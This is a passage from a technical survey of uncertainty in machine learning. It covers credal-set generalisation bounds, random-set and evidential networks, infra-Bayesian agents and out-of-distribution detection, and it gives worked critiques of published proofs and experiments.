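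Another corollary covers a source that changes partway through the $n$ examples. It requires the developer to know when the change happened, because one model is fitted to the examples before the change and another to those after it. The proof also combines two guarantees that each hold with 95% confidence, which supports only 90% confidence that both hold, not the 95% stated.

### Cuzzolin's versions of realisability

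Cuzzolin considers a harder problem, in which the training data come from one distribution in the set but the guarantee has to cover the worst distribution in it. The classical proof assumes realisability, meaning that a perfect model exists, so the chosen model makes no training errors. With a set of distributions, that assumption can take more than one form.

Credal realisability requires only that some model is perfect under some distribution in the set. This isn't enough for the proof, because the training data may come from a different distribution, under which that model makes mistakes. One fix is to assume that the training data come from a distribution under which the model is perfect. The other is uniform credal realisability, which requires every distribution in the set to have a perfect model, though not necessarily the same one.

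If each source in the set has a model that is never wrong on it, there is usually a single model that is never wrong on any of them. When the set consists of the mixtures of finitely many sources, it includes a mixture that gives weight to all of them. A model that is never wrong on that mixture is never wrong on any of its components, so it is never wrong on any source in the set.

Even this strong assumption is not enough for a useful guarantee. A learner trained only on young patients can still pick a model that is wrong about every old patient. A valid bound needs something more, such as the diameter or an assumption that the training source covers the others. Cuzzolin only sketches the result and gives no explicit formula for the bound. In a research agenda from the same year, Cuzzolin also proposes that a learner should return a convex set of models rather than a single model.

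### Without a perfect model

Theorem 4.5 of Caprio and colleagues drops the assumption of a perfect model and bounds how much worse $\hat f$ is than the best model in the class:

$$R_P(\hat f)-\min_{f\in\mathcal F}R_P(f)\le\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{2\,(\ln b'+\ln(2/\delta))}{n}}.$$

Here $b'$ is the number of models whose empirical risk differs from their true risk by more than $\varepsilon/2$ under at least one extreme point of the set. But the union bound works only for a list of models fixed before anyone sees the data, and the list counted in $b'$ depends on the sample because empirical risk does.

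For example, suppose each of 100 models independently has a 1% chance of looking much better on the sample than it really is. The chance that at least one does is 63%, but when this happens, usually only one or two do. Counting just those would put the risk of being misled at 1% or 2%, because it ignores the 98 or 99 other models that could have misled the developer instead. The proof therefore fails. The classical bound, which counts all the models, still holds but does not use the credal set.

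The paper's experiment did not reveal the problem, partly because its figures don't come from the theorem's formula. The figures for the new bound are 0.760 at $n=10$ and 0.076 at $n=100$. These are the classical values for a class with a perfect model, but the experiment added noise to the labels so that no model would be perfect. The formula above gives at least 0.859 and 0.272, even if only one model counts. The figures for the classical bound are also too low. They are 0.849 and 0.268, which are the values with base-10 logarithms, while natural logarithms give 1.288 and 0.407.

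The measured excess risks, 0.20 and 0.04, are below all of these numbers, so the comparison could hardly have failed. It also didn't match the theorem, which is about a model chosen using data from the new source. Caprio and colleagues chose their model using the three earlier training sets and then evaluated it on the new source.

### Infinite classes

Theorem 4.9 extends the approach to infinite classes with Rademacher complexity, the measure of how well a class can fit random signs. The classical bound uses the complexity under the true distribution, which is unknown. The credal version uses the highest complexity at any extreme point of the set:

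$$R_P(\hat f)-\min_{f\in\mathcal F}R_P(f)\le 4\sup_{P'\in\mathrm{ex}\,\mathcal P}\mathrm{Rad}_n(P')+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $\mathrm{ex}\,\mathcal P$ is the set of extreme points, and $\mathrm{Rad}_n(P')$ is the average complexity of the models' losses on samples of size $n$ from $P'$.

This fails because complexity, unlike risk, does not average out over mixtures. It depends on a whole sample, and a sample from a mixture can contain examples from several sources. Suppose $n=2$ and there are two extreme distributions, each of which always produces its own single case, and the models can have any combination of losses on the two cases. Under either extreme distribution, the two examples are identical, so each model has the same loss on both, and the complexity is 1/4. Under the equal mixture, the two examples differ half the time. The losses can then match the two signs separately,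 so the complexity rises to 3/8.

With enough sources, the theorem itself is false. Suppose there are a million possible patient records, every patient is ill, and each extreme distribution produces just one record. Suppose also that the class contains every labelling of the records. The best model then makes no errors, so with 1,000 examples the formula gives an upper bound of about 14% on the chosen model's error rate, with 95% confidence. But a learner could choose the model that calls a patient ill only if the patient's record was in the sample. This model makes no training errors, but if all records are equally common, it is wrong about at least 99.9% of new patients.

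The error is much less serious when there are few sources. If the complexity under each of $K$ sources is at most $c/\sqrt m$ for samples of every size $m$, then under any mixture of them it is at most $\sqrt K\,c/\sqrt n$. The proof splits the sample by source and lets the class fit each part separately. With three sources, multiplying the complexity term by about 1.7 therefore repairs the bound. A developer can also estimate the complexity from the $n$ examples, as in the classical theory, and then needs no credal set. Caprio and colleagues object that this estimate may be poor when $n$ is small, but the standard bound already includes a term for that.

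The NeurIPS 2024 proceedings page for Caprio and colleagues' paper shows no correction. Later work has used the corollaries of all three theorems unchanged.

### Splitting the diameter into environments and labellers

That later work is *Structured Credal Learning*, by Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026). They object that a single diameter combines covariate shift with disagreement over labels, although the two call for different remedies. They build their credal set from a list of environments (input distributions) and a list of labellers (rules for $P(y\mid x)$). The set contains every pairing of an environment with a labeller, and all mixtures of these pairings.

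Let $\eta_X$ be the largest distance between two environments, $\eta_Y$ the largest average disagreement between two labellers in any one environment, and $\bar\eta$ their largest disagreement about any single input. Venkatesh and colleagues prove that

$$\max(\eta_X,\eta_Y)\le\text{diameter}\le\eta_X+\min\big(\eta_Y,\ (1-\eta_X)\,\bar\eta\big).$$

Suppose two doctors agree about young patients, but one diagnoses the disease in 20% of old patients and the other in 50%. At clinic A, where 10% of patients are old, the average disagreement is 3 points. At clinic B, where half are old, it is 15 points. The environments are 0.4 apart, so the diameter lies between 0.40 and 0.55 (a direct calculation gives 0.40). Someone who measured the disagreement only at A would greatly underestimate it at B. Venkatesh and colleagues call this the gating effect, because the mix of inputs determines how much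 of the disagreement appears in the average.

The result is most useful when there is only one environment, because the diameter is then the largest average disagreement between any two labellers. If each labeller always gives the same patient the same label, the developer can measure the diameter without knowing the correct labels, by having all the labellers label the same cases. With 10 labellers, about 375 cases are enough to estimate it to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence.

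If labellers sometimes answer at random, their observed disagreement is an upper limit on the diameter. Two labellers who each make independent mistakes on 10% of yes-or-no questions disagree 18% of the time, but their answers have the same probabilities, so the distance between them is zero. The paper wrongly gives 18% as the exact diameter in this case, though overestimating the diameter is a conservative error.

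Disagreement makes some error unavoidable. If two doctors give opposite diagnoses for 10% of patients, any model must contradict one of them about each of those patients, so its error rate is at least 5% according to at least one doctor. Venkatesh and colleagues prove more generally that the worst-case error is at least half the diameter, so a penalty proportional to the diameter is the best possible in the worst case.

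Venkatesh and colleagues' experiments use only synthetic data. Across 20 environments and 10 labellers, the true distances always fell within the theoretical limits. When both the environment and the labeller changed, the upper limit exceeded the true distance by an average of 0.10 for labellers with fixed answers and 0.17 for those that gave probabilities. Venkatesh and colleagues use the sampling terms of Caprio and colleagues, including the two with errors, when they apply these distances to a model's risk. The decomposition of the diameter doesn't depend on those terms, so it still holds.

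### When each observation is a set

Learning theory used random sets earlier to model vague observations, whereas credal learning theory deals with doubt over which source produces the observations. *Some theoretical results of learning theory based on random sets* (Ha, Pedrycz and colleagues, 2009) treats each example as a set, such as a die roll that an observer knows only to be 1 or 2. It proves a law of large numbers for such samples and a version of the classical theorem on when empirical risk minimisation works. *Bounds on the rate of convergence of learning processes* (Ha, Chen and colleagues, 2011) adds a form of Hoeffding's inequality and a VC dimension for random sets, and derives bounds that hold for any distribution of the samples.

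(Some PAC-Bayes research also refers to random sets, but there the random set is a collection of models, such as those that a training run passes through. The data still come from a single distribution, so these bounds don't address a change of source.)

*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (Wang and Chau, 2026) gives a bound for vague labels, replacing each label with a credal set. If 7 of 10 annotators call a picture a cat, the set contains every distribution that gives "cat" a probability of at least 70%. The network makes two predictions, one trained against the least favourable distribution in each set and one against the most favourable, and averages them. The bound on the loss of the averaged prediction has the usual sampling terms and a penalty proportional to the average width of the label sets. Collecting more pictures with equally vague labels does not reduce that penalty.

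The penalty can be large. If the average width were 0.3, as in the cat example, and the network's raw scores for the classes ranged from −5 to 5, the penalty would be 3 nats, more than the 2.3-nat loss from guessing uniformly among ten classes. The bound also assumes that every set contains the true label probabilities, which 10 annotators can't ensure. In the cat example, the set excludes the true probabilities if people in general would call the picture a cat only 60% of the time.

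The method did better than the bound suggests. On photographs with about 50 human labels each, it matched the 87.0% accuracy of an ensemble of five networks, and its predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for the ensemble. The training and test images came from similar sources, and the theorem also assumes that the input distribution doesn't shift.

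### Agents that plan for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, developed mainly by the AI safety researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, uses sets of distributions to choose actions. An agent keeps a set of hypotheses about its environment and picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the set. When evidence rules out some outcomes, the agent records the reward it would have received in them. This is meant to ensure that the best plan before the evidence is still the best afterwards, which ordinary updating of a credal set does not guarantee.

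*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian agent for simple problems. In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms that give a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and 0.7, without knowing which is which. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also occasionally gives a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent leaves the probability that the world is risky unspecified, while a Bayesian agent has to choose one. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with the best policy for the actual world.

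| Risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with a correct prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to high regret. A regret of 39.6 equals the loss from pulling the poorer arm 99 times.

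The Bayesian agent's failure also depended on an extreme prior. The reported regrets imply that the trap reduces the reward by 1,000 on about 1% of pulls, which lowers the better arm's average reward in a risky world by 10. An agent that assigned risky worlds a probability above 4% would therefore avoid that arm too.

Aryal and colleagues also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice, so the environment depends on the agent's policy. The infra-Bayesian agent chose the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy, but it knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. The implementation handles only small problems with finitely many outcomes, and its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

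## Can a network recognise inputs its training data did not cover?

A network can often recognise inputs that look very different from its training data, but no method can recognise every kind of unfamiliar input from the training data alone. The bounds over credal sets require a developer to state in advance where a new data source may lie. A detector instead scores how unfamiliar each input looks as it arrives, and the system can pass inputs with high scores to a person.

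Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input comes from the training distribution. Open-set recognition means classifying members of the known classes while rejecting members of classes that were absent from training, such as the patients at clinic B whose illness is not on the model's list. The two tasks can call for different actions. A pneumonia X-ray from a new type of scanner is out of distribution, but an open-set classifier should still label it because pneumonia is a known class.

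Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the hospital studies. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. It doesn't account for how rare unfamiliar inputs are. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width and the developer sets the threshold to flag 5% of familiar inputs, a detector with an AUROC of 95% catches about 75% of unfamiliar ones. If only 1 input in 100 is unfamiliar, 10,000 inputs then produce about 75 correct flags and 495 false ones. A detector with an AUROC of 60% would catch only about 10 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs.

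### Ensembles, Bayesian networks and evidential networks

An ordinary classification network gives each class a probability, and the simplest detector of unfamiliar inputs measures how spread out those probabilities are, usually by their entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes have half each. It is also high for familiar inputs that are ambiguous, and it can be low for unfamiliar ones because the network has to divide all the probability among the classes it was given. In an example from Manchingal and colleagues, an ordinary network gave a rotated handwritten 8 a 99.95% probability of being a 6.

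Two popular methods look for disagreement between several networks. A deep ensemble consists of networks that a developer trains separately from different random starting points. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single setting, and the developer draws several settings from it. Either way, the result is a list of predictions $p_1,\dots,p_M$ for the same input. Their disagreement is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual ones:

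$$\mathrm{MI}=H\Big(\frac1M\sum_{m}p_m\Big)-\frac1M\sum_{m}H(p_m).$$

The disagreement between networks is an estimate of mutual information, a common measure of epistemic uncertainty. If two networks both give a patient a 50% chance of illness, the total entropy is 1 bit and the disagreement is zero. If one gives 10% and the other 90%, the total is still 1 bit, but 0.53 bits of it is disagreement.

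The networks are expected to differ on unfamiliar inputs because the training data make them agree only on familiar ones, but nothing guarantees that they will differ. If five networks all learn that a metal token in the corner of an X-ray means pneumonia, they will all diagnose pneumonia in a healthy patient whose X-ray has one.

Evidential methods need only one network and one prediction per input. The network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which act like counts of imaginary observations. With two classes, counts of 2 and 2 give each class a probability of 50%, as do counts of 200 and 200, but the spread around that probability is wide with the small counts and narrow with the large ones.

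### How a random-set network works

The random-set neural network of Manchingal and colleagues outputs a belief function, so it can put weight on "cat or dog" without dividing that weight between the two classes. It differs from an ordinary network only in its final layers and its loss function.

The first step is to choose which sets of classes to use, because ten classes have 1,024 subsets and a thousand have far too many to list. Manchingal and colleagues run the training images through an already trained network, compress the features to three dimensions, and fit each class with an ellipsoid that covers 95% of its images. They keep the sets of classes whose ellipsoids overlap most, measured as the shared volume divided by the total volume. For CIFAR-10 they keep 20 such sets and add the ten single classes, which makes 30 outputs. For ImageNet they keep 3,000 sets.

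Next come the training targets. For each set $A$, the target $t_A$ is 1 if the set contains the true class and 0 otherwise, so a picture of a cat has a target of 1 for {cat} and for {cat, dog}. The network outputs a belief $b_A$ between 0 and 1 for each set separately. The loss for one image is

$$-\frac{1}{|\mathcal O|}\sum_{A\in\mathcal O}\big[t_A\ln b_A+(1-t_A)\ln(1-b_A)\big]+\alpha M_r+\beta M_s,$$

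where $\mathcal O$ is the list of chosen sets. The last two terms are needed because separate outputs may not form a valid belief function. The mass of a set is its belief minus the masses of the smaller sets inside it. $M_r$ penalises negative masses, and $M_s$ penalises masses that add up to more than 1. Both weights, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, are 0.001. Since such small penalties don't guarantee validity, after training the method also sets any negative masses to zero and gives whatever mass is missing to the set of all classes.

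Suppose there are three classes and one chosen pair, and the network outputs 0.5 for {cat}, 0.2 for {dog}, 0 for {truck} and 0.9 for {cat, dog}. The mass of the pair is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2, and the remaining 0.1 goes to the set of all three classes. Sharing each mass equally among the members of its set gives pignistic probabilities of 63% for cat, 33% for dog and 3% for truck, so the network's answer is "cat".

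The method measures uncertainty by the entropy of the pignistic probabilities and by the credal width. The credal width is the difference between the highest and lowest probability that the belief function allows for the predicted class. Here the probability of cat lies between 0.5 and 0.8, so the width is 0.3.

### Results against other methods

Manchingal and colleagues trained each method on CIFAR-10 and tested whether its score separated new CIFAR-10 images from those in SVHN (house numbers) and Intel Image (mostly landscapes). They repeated the test with methods trained on ImageNet, using ImageNet-O for comparison. ImageNet-O contains pictures from outside ImageNet's thousand classes that a trained network had confidently assigned to one of them.

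| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, Intel Image | AUROC, ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-set network | 93.5% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 60.4% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 92.7% | 93.8% | 94.3% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary network | 92.1% | 93.1% | 87.8% | 54.3% |
| Epistemic neural network | 91.6% | 92.8% | 85.7% | 54.7% |
| Bayesian, Laplace Bridge | 90.0% | 88.1% | 82.2% | 41.1% |
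| Bayesian, function-space | 80.3% | 80.6% | 74.3% | 50.6% |

(The epistemic neural network is a cheaper relative of the ensemble.)

The random-set network came first every time, but its lead over the ensemble is only 1.1 points on SVHN, smaller than on Intel Image and ImageNet-O. Choices within the method matter about as much on SVHN. Compressing the features with a different standard algorithm lowered its AUROC to 94.3%, and using all the subsets instead of 20 groups lowered it to 93.4%, below the ensemble. The comparison may be unfair to some of the other methods because all the methods shared one training schedule. Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that the function-space method does better in its original paper, which used a smaller network and more data augmentation.

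These AUROC figures also give little evidence about the value of sets, because the score behind them is the entropy of the pignistic probabilities, a single distribution that does not retain the width of the credal set. Testing detection in a version without groups would show how much the groups contribute. Manchingal and colleagues found that such a version was slightly less accurate than the full method, but they did not compare detection.

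Credal width works well on the easier tests, averaging 0.007 on the familiar CIFAR-10 images, 0.26 on SVHN and 0.59 on Intel Image. It barely changed between ImageNet and ImageNet-O, rising from 0.24 to 0.27, which is about an eighth of the standard deviation within either collection. A different network architecture separated the two better (0.11 against 0.19). Manchingal and colleagues attribute the small difference to the way ImageNet-O was assembled, from unfamiliar pictures that a network had confidently misclassified, but a detector is supposed to catch such mistakes.

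The method is cheap. It took about a third longer to train than an ordinary network and no longer to run, while the ensemble took five times as long to train. (The reported running times, 2 milliseconds per image against 13 seconds for the ensemble, exaggerate the difference. Five passes through a network should take about 10 milliseconds.)

The random-set network's apparent resistance to attack should be interpreted more cautiously. Manchingal and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images by repeatedly nudging the pixels in whichever direction raised the loss. The ordinary network's accuracy fell to 0%, while the random-set network's stayed at 60%, however large the permitted changes. They explain that where the network is very confident and correct, the gradient is zero, so the attack leaves the image unchanged. The result therefore doesn't show that the network would withstand a well-chosen change.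 An attack that doesn't use gradients would be a better test.

The approach also works on text. A random-set classifier of BBC news articles, built on a small version of the language model BERT, separated the articles from tweets with an AUROC of 95.2%, against 56.7% for ordinary BERT. *Random-Set Large Language Models* (Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) extended the method to text generation. Its versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Phi-2 predict belief functions over groups of tokens, and they answered more questions correctly than the standard versions on two question-answering datasets.

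### Does the width reflect how much data there was?

The stated motivation for random-set networks is training data that are scarce or unrepresentative, yet none of the experiments, including those in the appendices, varies the size of the training set. A direct test would train the network on 400, 4,000 and 40,000 CIFAR-10 images and check whether the credal width shrinks as the training set grows. The closest evidence is the news classifier, whose predictions on familiar articles had much higher entropy than those of ordinary BERT (0.54 against 0.03). Manchingal and colleagues attribute this to the small dataset, but ordinary BERT was trained on the same articles, so the difference must come from the method.

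There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. Suppose that among images with certain features, 70% are cats, 20% are dogs and 10% are trucks. For each set of classes, the loss is lowest when the output equals the probability that the set contains the true class. These probabilities are 0.7 for {cat}, 0.2 for {dog} and 0.9 for {cat, dog}, which leaves a mass of 0.9 − 0.7 − 0.2 = 0 on the pair. The outputs that minimise the loss are therefore ordinary probabilities with a credal width of zero.

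A width of zero is right when data is unlimited, because nothing remains to be learned, but wrong when data is scarce. Yet a network that fits ten training images perfectly has a width of zero on all ten, because each image has a single label. Neither penalty rewards putting mass on larger sets. Any width on new images comes from how the separate outputs happen to combine, much as an ensemble's disagreement comes from how its members happen to differ.

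A similar objection applies to evidential networks, because a label records what happened to one patient but not how much was known about that patient's chances. If half of all similar patients are ill, and an evidential network is scored by the average log loss over its Dirichlet distribution, counts of 2 and 2 give an expected loss of 0.83, while counts of 200 and 200 give 0.69. The narrower distribution has the lower loss even if the network was trained on only four such patients. Developers can add a penalty that favours wide distributions, but then the strength of the penalty determines the width.

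Hoarau (2026) reports in *Can We Trust Our Models?* that Bengs, Jürgens and their colleagues have shown that evidential networks cannot behave in some of the ways expected of them. According to Hoarau, the general conclusion is that these networks are unsuitable for measuring epistemic uncertainty. Manchingal and colleagues cite the same line of work against evidential methods, arguing that epistemic uncertainty should shrink with more data, but they do not show that their own method meets this requirement.

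The credal width rises from 0.007 to 0.26 on house numbers, which makes it a useful warning that an input is unfamiliar, whatever causes the rise. But this does not show that a width of 0.3 measures how far more data could move the probability.

Ensembles and Bayesian networks avoid this objection because their spread doesn't come from a loss that scores it directly, but their uncertainty estimates can still be incomplete. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jiménez and colleagues retrained models on many datasets drawn from a known synthetic process. The uncertainty estimates captured only part of the variation between the retrained models and none of the error they all shared.

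### Is OOD detection the right test?

Detection scores are popular partly because they are easy to compute, requiring only two collections of images. But Paplhám and colleagues argue that a good detector and a good measure of epistemic uncertainty are different things, even in theory.

The best possible detector ranks inputs by the ratio $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$, which compares how common an input is among unfamiliar cases with how common it is among familiar ones. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no other score detects more unfamiliar inputs at the same rate of false alarms. This ratio doesn't depend on labels or on the classifier's mistakes. Mutual information and similar measures instead estimate regret, which is the model's expected loss on an input minus the lowest expected loss any predictor could achieve there.

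Either the ratio or the regret can be high while the other is low. For old patients at clinic B the ratio is 5, but if the 20% error rate on them is irreducible, the regret is zero. A model too simple to fit a complicated pattern among young patients has a high regret on them, even though the training data covers them well. More data from A would reduce the regret of a good learner but leave the ratio unchanged.

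To see whether this matters in practice, Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods on images that many people had labelled. They calculated the regret by using the spread of the human answers in place of the true label probabilities. They ranked the methods by how well their scores identified regret, and compared this ranking with the rankings from other tests. In the table, 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation.

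| Ranking compared with the regret ranking | CIFAR-10H | Five specialist datasets (median) | Age of faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same test after retraining | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| OOD detection, similar images | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| OOD detection, very different images | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

(CIFAR-10H has about fifty human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. The specialist datasets cover subjects such as tree species, and have a single set of OOD images each. Paplhám and colleagues left three more out of the medians because the regret ranking there changed too much from one training run to the next. Active learning uses the scores to choose which images to label next, and selective prediction uses them to decide when the model should abstain.)

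With only fourteen methods, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.65. The contrast with selective prediction is much too large to be explained by the small sample. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation with OOD detection also varied with the choice of loss, and was between 0.22 and 0.53 for the other losses. A more basic limitation is that people's disagreement about a blurry picture need not match the true probabilities.

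Selective prediction did so well because, on most of these datasets, the images with the highest total error also had the highest regret, so one score could identify both. That may not hold elsewhere. When Paplhám and colleagues trained the networks on the full spread of human answers, the remaining error was mostly irreducible, and the correlation between total error and regret fell to 0.25 on one of the tree datasets.

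Detection is still useful. The optimal detector uses the same ratio as importance weighting, and this ratio shows where the training data are thin. Where it is infinite, the training data alone can't establish the regret, so a developer has good reason to want an alarm. But while a high AUROC is evidence that the alarm works, it doesn't show that the method's uncertainty is accurate on the inputs it accepts.

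### Sets and distributions built from the same predictions

Random-set, Bayesian and ensemble methods differ both in their networks and in how they represent uncertainty, so comparisons between them mix the two effects. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* by representing the same list of predictions, from one ensemble or Bayesian network, in two ways. The first gives every prediction equal weight. The second uses the lowest and highest probability for each class to define a credal set. The comparison covered six kinds of network, with ten training runs each, and three measures of uncertainty for each representation.

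| Measure | Version | AUROC, CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | AUROC, ships vs corrupted ships | Selective prediction, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Distribution | 76.6% | 82.5% | 98.1% |
| Variance of the class probabilities | Distribution | 76.9% | 83.0% | 98.2% |
| Wasserstein distance to a central prediction | Distribution | 81.7% | 85.1% | 98.2% |
| Highest minus lowest entropy | Credal set | 78.0% | 79.3% | 97.6% |
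| Widest probability interval for any event | Credal set | 80.4% | 84.6% | 98.2% |
| Generalised Hartley measure | Credal set | 83.0% | 85.6% | 98.2% |

(The last column is the average accuracy on the images that remain as the model abstains on more and more of the uncertain ones.)

The choice of measure mattered more than the choice between credal sets and distributions, neither of which was better throughout. The best measure for credal sets beat the best one for distributions by 1.3 points on SVHN, while the measures for credal sets differed from one another by up to 5 points. In selective prediction the differences were tiny, with the Wasserstein distance slightly ahead in statistical tests.

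The entropy difference can lose information about how wide a set of probabilities is. With two classes, it is 1 bit whether a probability lies between 0 and 50% or between 0 and 100%. The generalised Hartley measure, $\sum_A m(A)\log_2|A|$, adds up the mass that is not divided between individual classes, giving more weight to larger sets. It is 0.5 for the first interval and 1 for the second. However, computing it requires going through every subset of the classes, which is impossible for ImageNet.

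A single outlying network can also affect a credal set more than it affects mutual information. If four networks give a patient a 90% chance of illness and one gives 10%, the interval is as wide as when the networks split evenly between those predictions, but the mutual information is 0.36 bits instead of about 0.5. This sensitivity may help in detection, where one outlying prediction can be a useful warning, but it also means that one badly trained network can widen the interval.

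Wang and colleagues left random sets out because they know of no general way to build one from an arbitrary list of predictions. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions*, Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2025) had already proposed a way to convert such lists into approximate belief functions. They take the lowest probability that any prediction on the list assigns to each set of classes, calculate masses from these probabilities, and set any negative masses to zero. They then score every method by the distance from the true label to the nearest point of its credal set, plus $\lambda$ times the set's imprecision.

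The result depends heavily on $\lambda$. With ten classes, a network that outputs total ignorance for every image has a distance of zero and an imprecision of $\ln 10$, or 2.3. An ordinary network that gives the true class a probability of 50% has a distance of 0.69 and no imprecision. The first network therefore scores better whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.3. The user must choose $\lambda$ based on how much precision matters in the application.

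### Epistemic calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecast is 30%. Hoarau extends this to networks that output a spread of predictions for two-class problems. Such a network is epistemically calibrated if, for every spread, the frequency of the positive class among the inputs that receive it equals the average prediction.

Hoarau shows that this is equivalent to a condition on the variance. Let $r$ be the true frequency in a group, and let $\phi$ be a prediction drawn at random from the spread, with mean $\mu$. Then

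$$\mathbb E[(r-\phi)^2]=(r-\mu)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\phi),$$

so the average squared error of the individual predictions equals their variance exactly when $r=\mu$. The proposed measure, the expected epistemic calibration error, estimates the difference between the two sides from test data.

Suppose half of an ensemble's members predict a 10% chance of illness for a group of patients and the other half predict 50%. The average prediction is 30% and the variance is 0.04. If 30% of the group are ill, the members' average squared error relative to that rate is also 0.04, so the ensemble passes. If 50% are ill, the average squared error is 0.08 and the ensemble fails.

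But an ensemble whose members all gave these patients 30% would also pass, with a variance of zero, because the variance appears on both sides of the equation and cancels. The criterion can detect a spread that is associated with biased averages, for example when the patients on whom the members disagree are ill more often than predicted. It can't show whether a spread is too wide or too narrow for the amount of data behind it.

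That limits the conclusions that can be drawn from one of the few experiments that vary the training-set size. On an artificial problem, Hoarau found that the error of a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) fell from 0.07 with 10 training examples to 0.007 with more than 50, then levelled off. This shows that the forest's averages became more reliable, but not whether its spread correctly reflected the shortage of data at 10 examples.

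Hoarau split CIFAR-10 into ten yes-or-no problems. The two methods that did best on them randomly switch off parts of a network to produce varied predictions. Bayesian logistic regression was nearly perfect on the artificial problem, where a straight boundary is correct, but among the worst on the CIFAR-10 photographs. A method's calibration therefore depends on whether its model suits the problem.

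### When detection is learnable

The training data contain no unfamiliar inputs to learn from, a more basic obstacle that better scores can't remove. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that, in several broad settings, no learner that sees only familiar, labelled data can approach the best detector in its class for every possible set of unfamiliar inputs.

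The simplest obstacle is that unfamiliar inputs can overlap with familiar ones. Suppose that clinic A's patients have blood values from 1 to 100, with 10% of them above 90, and that half of the patients in use will be of an unfamiliar kind. The unfamiliar patients might all have values above 100, or they might have values between 91 and 100, distributed just like those of the familiar patients in that range. The training data are the same in both cases, so a network cannot learn from them which case it will face.

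A detector that accepts values from 91 to 100 makes no mistakes in the first world, but in the second it misses every unfamiliar patient, an error rate of 50%. A detector that rejects those values flags a tenth of the familiar patients by mistake, an error rate of 5% in both worlds. Rejecting is therefore best only in the second world, and no amount of data from A can show which world it is. Fang and colleagues show that success requires a single model to do as well as possible on familiar and unfamiliar inputs at the same time, which is generally impossible when the two overlap.

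Detection can remain unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for a class of models with a finite VC dimension and a large enough range of possible inputs. The learner has to guess how far the familiar region extends beyond its examples, and some unfamiliar inputs may lie where it guessed wrong. If there are only finitely many possible inputs, a detector can avoid this guess by memorising the familiar ones and rejecting everything else, because with enough examples it will have seen all the familiar ones.

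These theorems rule out a detector that handles every kind of unfamiliar input, but not one that works for a restricted kind, such as house numbers against photographs of animals and vehicles. A benchmark result may therefore not hold for kinds of input outside the benchmark. Some developers train their detectors on examples of unfamiliar inputs, but Manchingal and colleagues point out that such examples may be unavailable and don't guarantee protection against other kinds.

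### What unlabelled cases from deployment can prove

An open-set classifier can do more if the developer has a sample of unlabelled inputs from the place where it will be used. Assume that a share $s$ of clinic B's patients have a new disease, and that the rest have the same distribution of inputs as A's patients. Then for any group of inputs $G$, the known kinds of patient alone account for at least $(1-s)P(G)$ of B's patients, so

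$$Q(G)\ge(1-s)\,P(G),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad s\ge1-\frac{Q(G)}{P(G)}.$$

If 40% of A's patients have a normal result on some blood test but only 36% of B's do, then, allowing for sampling error in the two percentages, at least 10% of B's patients must have the new disease. This can be established without diagnosing any of them. A classifier limited to the old labels will misclassify all of these patients, so its error rate at B is also at least 10%.

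A lower limit is all that this assumption gives. To find $s$ exactly, the developer needs a group that the new disease never enters. If it always makes the blood test abnormal, then $s$ is exactly 10%, and the probability that a patient with input $x$ has the new disease follows from the two distributions:

$$\Pr(\text{new}\mid x)=1-(1-s)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

For example, if a rash occurs in 5% of A's patients and 14% of B's, the probability that a patient at B with the rash has the new disease is 1 − 0.9 × 0.05/0.14, or about 68%. The clinic could send such patients for further tests.

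The calculation fails if B's other patients differ from A's. For example, older patients may have fewer normal blood tests, so if B's patients are older, the age difference would look like a new disease. If the share of older patients is the only other difference, the clinic can make the comparison within each age group. Otherwise the clinic can't use the unlabelled data to distinguish a new disease from a change in the other patients, and someone has to examine some patients.

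## Can prediction sets and abstention guarantee an error rate?

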